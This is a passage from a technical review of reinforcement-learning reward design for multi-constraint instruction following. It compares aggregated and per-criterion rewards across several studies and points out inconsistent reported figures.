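The baseline is also weak, so almost any fix to it could produce a large gain. PPO with the single reward model scored only 2.8 points above supervised fine-tuning and 5.6 points below DPO. Dong and colleagues measured 58.0% for Qwen3-0.6B, which is less than a tenth of the size.

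IFEval mainly checks form, such as length, lists and capital letters, but the hierarchical rule gives format little influence on the reward. Paunova designed the rule so that format can reduce the reward by at most 20%. The predicted weights add up to 1, so if they are equal, $w_{\text{fmt}}$ is 0.25 and the second bracket ranges only from 0.80 to 0.85. Perfect format then raises the reward by about 6%. Conflict detection can cut the format weight by a further 70%. Yet the hierarchical rule and conflict detection each added about 5 points on IFEval. The correctness and structure heads may also have rewarded compliance with the format, but Paunova doesn't test this.

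The gate's 0.7 threshold is a problem because preference training determines only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score from a head would fit the labels equally well, but it would also lift every response above the threshold. Paunova describes no step that sets the zero point.

Several of the reported numbers conflict:

- The paper gives the accuracy of linear combination as 68.2% in one place and 58.7% in another. If 68.2% is right, the four heads account for 83% of the total gain, and adding the hierarchical rule made the model worse.
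- The reported effect size is 8.97 standard deviations. The standard deviations in the results, 1.6 and 1.8 points, imply about 19.
- Accuracy is 89.4% for prompts with one or two constraints, 76.8% for three or four, 58.2% for five or six, and 34.1% for seven or more. IFEval has no prompts with more than three constraints. For the prompts it does have, the first two rates would give an overall accuracy of 88%, not 73.8%.

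The last breakdown may come from a different set of prompts or a different way of counting constraints, but Paunova mentions neither.

Adding heads didn't always improve the score. With linear combination, two heads scored 54.3%, four scored 58.7% and six scored 55.2%. Paunova attributes the drop at six to too little data per head and to overlap between the heads, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.35 for four heads. This is a reason not to split criteria as finely as possible, though the result concerns training the reward model.

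In the study, splitting the reward made little difference to stability across training runs. Over five runs, IFEval accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 points with the full method and 1.8 with the single reward model.

### Joint success from one aggregated reward

A single number can also directly reward a response for meeting every constraint, as the all-or-nothing reward does. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with such a reward. The training used IFEval's own checker, so IFEval is a less independent test of that model.

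Even partial credit can go with large gains in joint success. In *ImpRIF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train models on instructions with hidden conditions, which the model has to work out from a fact, a calculation or an if-then rule. The reward adds up the fraction of constraints met, a bonus for beating a stronger model's answer, and a judge's score for the reasoning. The results for Qwen3-32B on their own test set were:

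| Training | Single constraints met | All constraints met |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 21.4% |
| Supervised only | 71.9% | 42.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 75.4% | 43.9% |
| Both | 80.8% | 57.6% |

Reinforcement learning on this summed reward doubled joint success without prior supervised training, but the test prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts. On outside benchmarks, the results were mixed. Reinforcement learning alone raised the all-constraints score on SysBench, a test of following system prompts, from 73.7% to 78.8%, but the score on Multi-Challenge fell from 44.2% to 43.4%. Yang and colleagues didn't train a version with separate channels, so a split reward might have done better.

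*MDP-GRPO* also uses an aggregated reward, the fraction of constraints met. It changes how GRPO samples responses and computes advantages:

1. It samples the responses in a group at different temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.0, so that they are less alike. (A higher temperature makes the choice of words more random.)
2. It adds a second advantage, which compares the reward $r$ with a fixed standard instead of the group. For $C$ constraints this is $\delta = 2\sqrt{C}\,(r - 0.5)$.
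3. It passes both advantages through a curve that limits their size and makes losses count for more than gains, then gives $\delta$ a weight of 20% in the total.

The second step produces an update even when every response has the same reward, but it doesn't recover the information lost in the sum. In the earlier group where credit for the deadline and blame for the exclamation mark cancelled, $\delta$ is +0.58 for each of the four notices, and the third step reduces it to +0.11. Training reinforces all four notices equally, so it still doesn't favor the deadline or discourage the exclamation mark.

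The table gives constraint-level accuracy averaged over prompts (the "soft" success rate), followed by prompt-level accuracy (the "hard" rate). Each group had eight responses. *MDP-GRPO*'s own test has 500 prompts, most with several constraints.

| Training | Gemma-2-2B, IFEval | Gemma-2-2B, own test | Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | Llama-3.2-3B, FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 / 45.1 | 54.8 / 18.8 | 54.2 / 46.8 | 69.7 / 59.8 |
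| GRPO | 73.7 / 62.4 | 68.4 / 29.0 | 66.1 / 58.5 | 68.4 / 58.9 |
| MDP-GRPO | 75.3 / 64.1 | 70.3 / 32.8 | 71.3 / 59.8 | 69.4 / 59.1 |

For Llama on IFEval, the full method raised the soft rate by 5.2 points over GRPO but the hard rate by only 1.3. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. With GRPO, training Llama in groups of four instead of eight gave a higher soft rate on IFEval (67.2 against 66.1) but a lower hard rate (55.0 against 58.5). A higher soft rate alone therefore doesn't show that more responses are fully usable.

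The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 5.0% in strict constraint satisfaction for Llama. Llama's largest gain over GRPO in hard rate is 4.0 points, from using the second advantage without the other changes. The tables don't report variation between training runs, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

### The same criteria, added or kept apart

A fairer test of separate channels keeps the criteria, the judge and the model the same and changes only how the scores are combined. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, come close to this. They trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions with 5 to 17 yes/no criteria each, and ran every method with five random seeds. One method adds the weighted criteria into a scalar for GRPO. Another is GDPO. Their own method, RVPO, rescales each criterion as GDPO does but replaces the average with a soft minimum:

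$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-kZ_j}\Big)$$

Here $Z_j$ is the rescaled score on criterion $j$ and $M$ is the number of criteria. When $k$ is close to 0, $A$ is the ordinary average. As $k$ grows, $A$ approaches the lowest of the scores, so a response can't easily make up for one bad failure with several successes. For the original four notices, a $k$ of 1 gives:

| Response | Average of the rescaled scores | Soft minimum |
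|---|---|---|
| y1 (deadline, exclamation mark) | +0.44 | −0.14 |
| y2 (no deadline, no exclamation mark) | +0.33 | +0.10 |
| y3 | −0.33 | −0.52 |
| y4 | −0.44 | −0.96 |

The soft minimum reverses the order of y1 and y2. Three of the four notices omit the deadline, so y2 gets only −0.58 for omitting it, whereas y1 gets −1.00 for the exclamation mark. The method penalizes a response for its worst score relative to the group, which isn't always the failure that matters most to the user.

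The results below are overall scores on HealthBench, first for the best checkpoint in each run and then for the last.

| Model size | Weighted sum | GDPO | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.179 / 0.064 | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.180 / 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 0.213 / 0.035 | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.214 / 0.152 |
| 14 billion | 0.232 / 0.039 | 0.207 / 0.042 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

At the best checkpoint, keeping the channels separate until after rescaling didn't help. GDPO tied with the weighted sum at the smallest model size and scored lower at 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The gap was nearly four standard errors at 7 billion but less than two at 14 billion, where GDPO's runs varied a lot (a standard deviation of 0.032, compared with 0.006 for the sum). The soft minimum clearly beat the sum only at 14 billion, where a single overall grade from the judge also did well, at 0.242.

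The soft minimum's main advantage is that it slowed the model's decline late in training. At 14 billion parameters, the weighted sum and GDPO had lost about 80% of their best score by the last checkpoint, while the soft minimum had lost 15%. This comparison somewhat favors the soft minimum, because Montero and colleagues chose its $k$ using the 7-billion-parameter model's HealthBench results, partly to do well at the last checkpoint.

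GDPO was also at a disadvantage because Montero and colleagues multiplied each criterion's reward by its importance weight before rescaling, which cancels the weights. The weighted sum kept them, so the two methods trained on different priorities. In a single run at 7 billion parameters, applying the weights after rescaling raised GDPO's best score from 0.198 to 0.213 and its final score from 0.026 to 0.213. This suggests that the lost weights explain part of GDPO's poor results, though one run is weak evidence.

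Favoring the weakest channel is also risky when a check is unreliable. Montero and colleagues randomly reversed half of the verdicts on one criterion. That criterion then had about 2.1 times an equal share of the influence on the advantage under a strict minimum, and about 1.2 times under the soft minimum. Neither method distinguished a criterion that was hard to satisfy from one with a faulty check.

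HealthBench's overall score gives partial credit, so none of this measures joint success. Liu and colleagues don't report joint success either, but they give the shares of mathematics answers that are correct and that are too long, which together limit the possible share that is both correct and short enough. For the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, that share is between 52.9% and 53.1% with GDPO and between 48.1% and 50.2% with GRPO, so GDPO is ahead wherever the true figures fall. The same calculation puts GDPO ahead in 7 of the 15 comparisons and GRPO ahead in 2, and is inconclusive in the other 6. Four of GDPO's seven wins involve the smallest model, whose GRPO run was already deteriorating.

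### Which study measured which kind of consistency

The table sorts the main studies by what differed between the runs they compared.

| Study | What differed | Only the split? | Consistency measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paunova | Reward model, combining rule, computing time, possibly labels | No | Joint success, stability across runs |
| Liu and colleagues | Rescaling before or after adding | Yes | Stability across runs; joint success only within limits |
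| Ichihara and colleagues | Rescaling before or after adding | Yes | None on instruction following |
| Montero and colleagues, sum against GDPO | Rescaling, which also cancelled the weights | Nearly | Stability across runs, late decline |
| Lan and colleagues | One class of criteria at a time, shorter lists for the judge | No | Average score over five seeds |
| Zhu and colleagues | Which words receive the credit | Yes | Retention |
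| Zhai and colleagues | Which words receive the credit | Yes | Joint success |
| *MDP-GRPO* | Sampling and advantages | No, one reward throughout | Joint success |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which instruction goes with a response | No, one reward throughout | Joint success |

The best direct evidence on satisfying all constraints at once comes from Zhai and colleagues, who compared two runs with the same rewards. Directing credit at particular words raised scores by 2 to 3 points on IFBench but barely raised them on IFEval. Both runs already had separate channels, so the gain doesn't show that separate channels themselves help.

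The evidence on stability is mixed. Liu and colleagues' GDPO runs on tool calling reached higher rewards than the GRPO runs but varied more in how long they took to learn the format.

Only Zhu and colleagues checked, for each criterion the model had met before training, whether it still met that criterion afterward. The model lost fewer of these criteria with their method than with equal credit. An overall score can hide such losses because new successes offset them.

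None of these studies compares separate and aggregated rewards on repeatability or on reworded prompts. Liu and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each mathematics question, which would have been enough to measure repeatability, but they reported only averages.

Rescaling may help with repeatability because it reduces lapses on constraints the model already meets almost every time, and even rare lapses add up over repeated tries. If the 7-billion-parameter model's overlong AIME answers (2.1% with GRPO, 0.2% with GDPO) were spread evenly over the questions, all 16 answers would be short enough on 71% of questions with GRPO and 97% with GDPO. The overlong answers probably cluster on the hardest questions, which would make the real gap smaller.

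For reworded prompts, training data may matter more than the reward. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on variants of IFEval prompts, after removing exact matches with the test, and the share of groups in which it passed every prompt rose above 45%. Fine-tuning on general instructions lowered that share slightly. They also generated several responses to each prompt and used a program to pick one that passed. With three responses per prompt, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model in their test, which had only one. The shop owner could use the same method for the word limit and the exclamation marks without retraining the model, but the tone would still need a judge.
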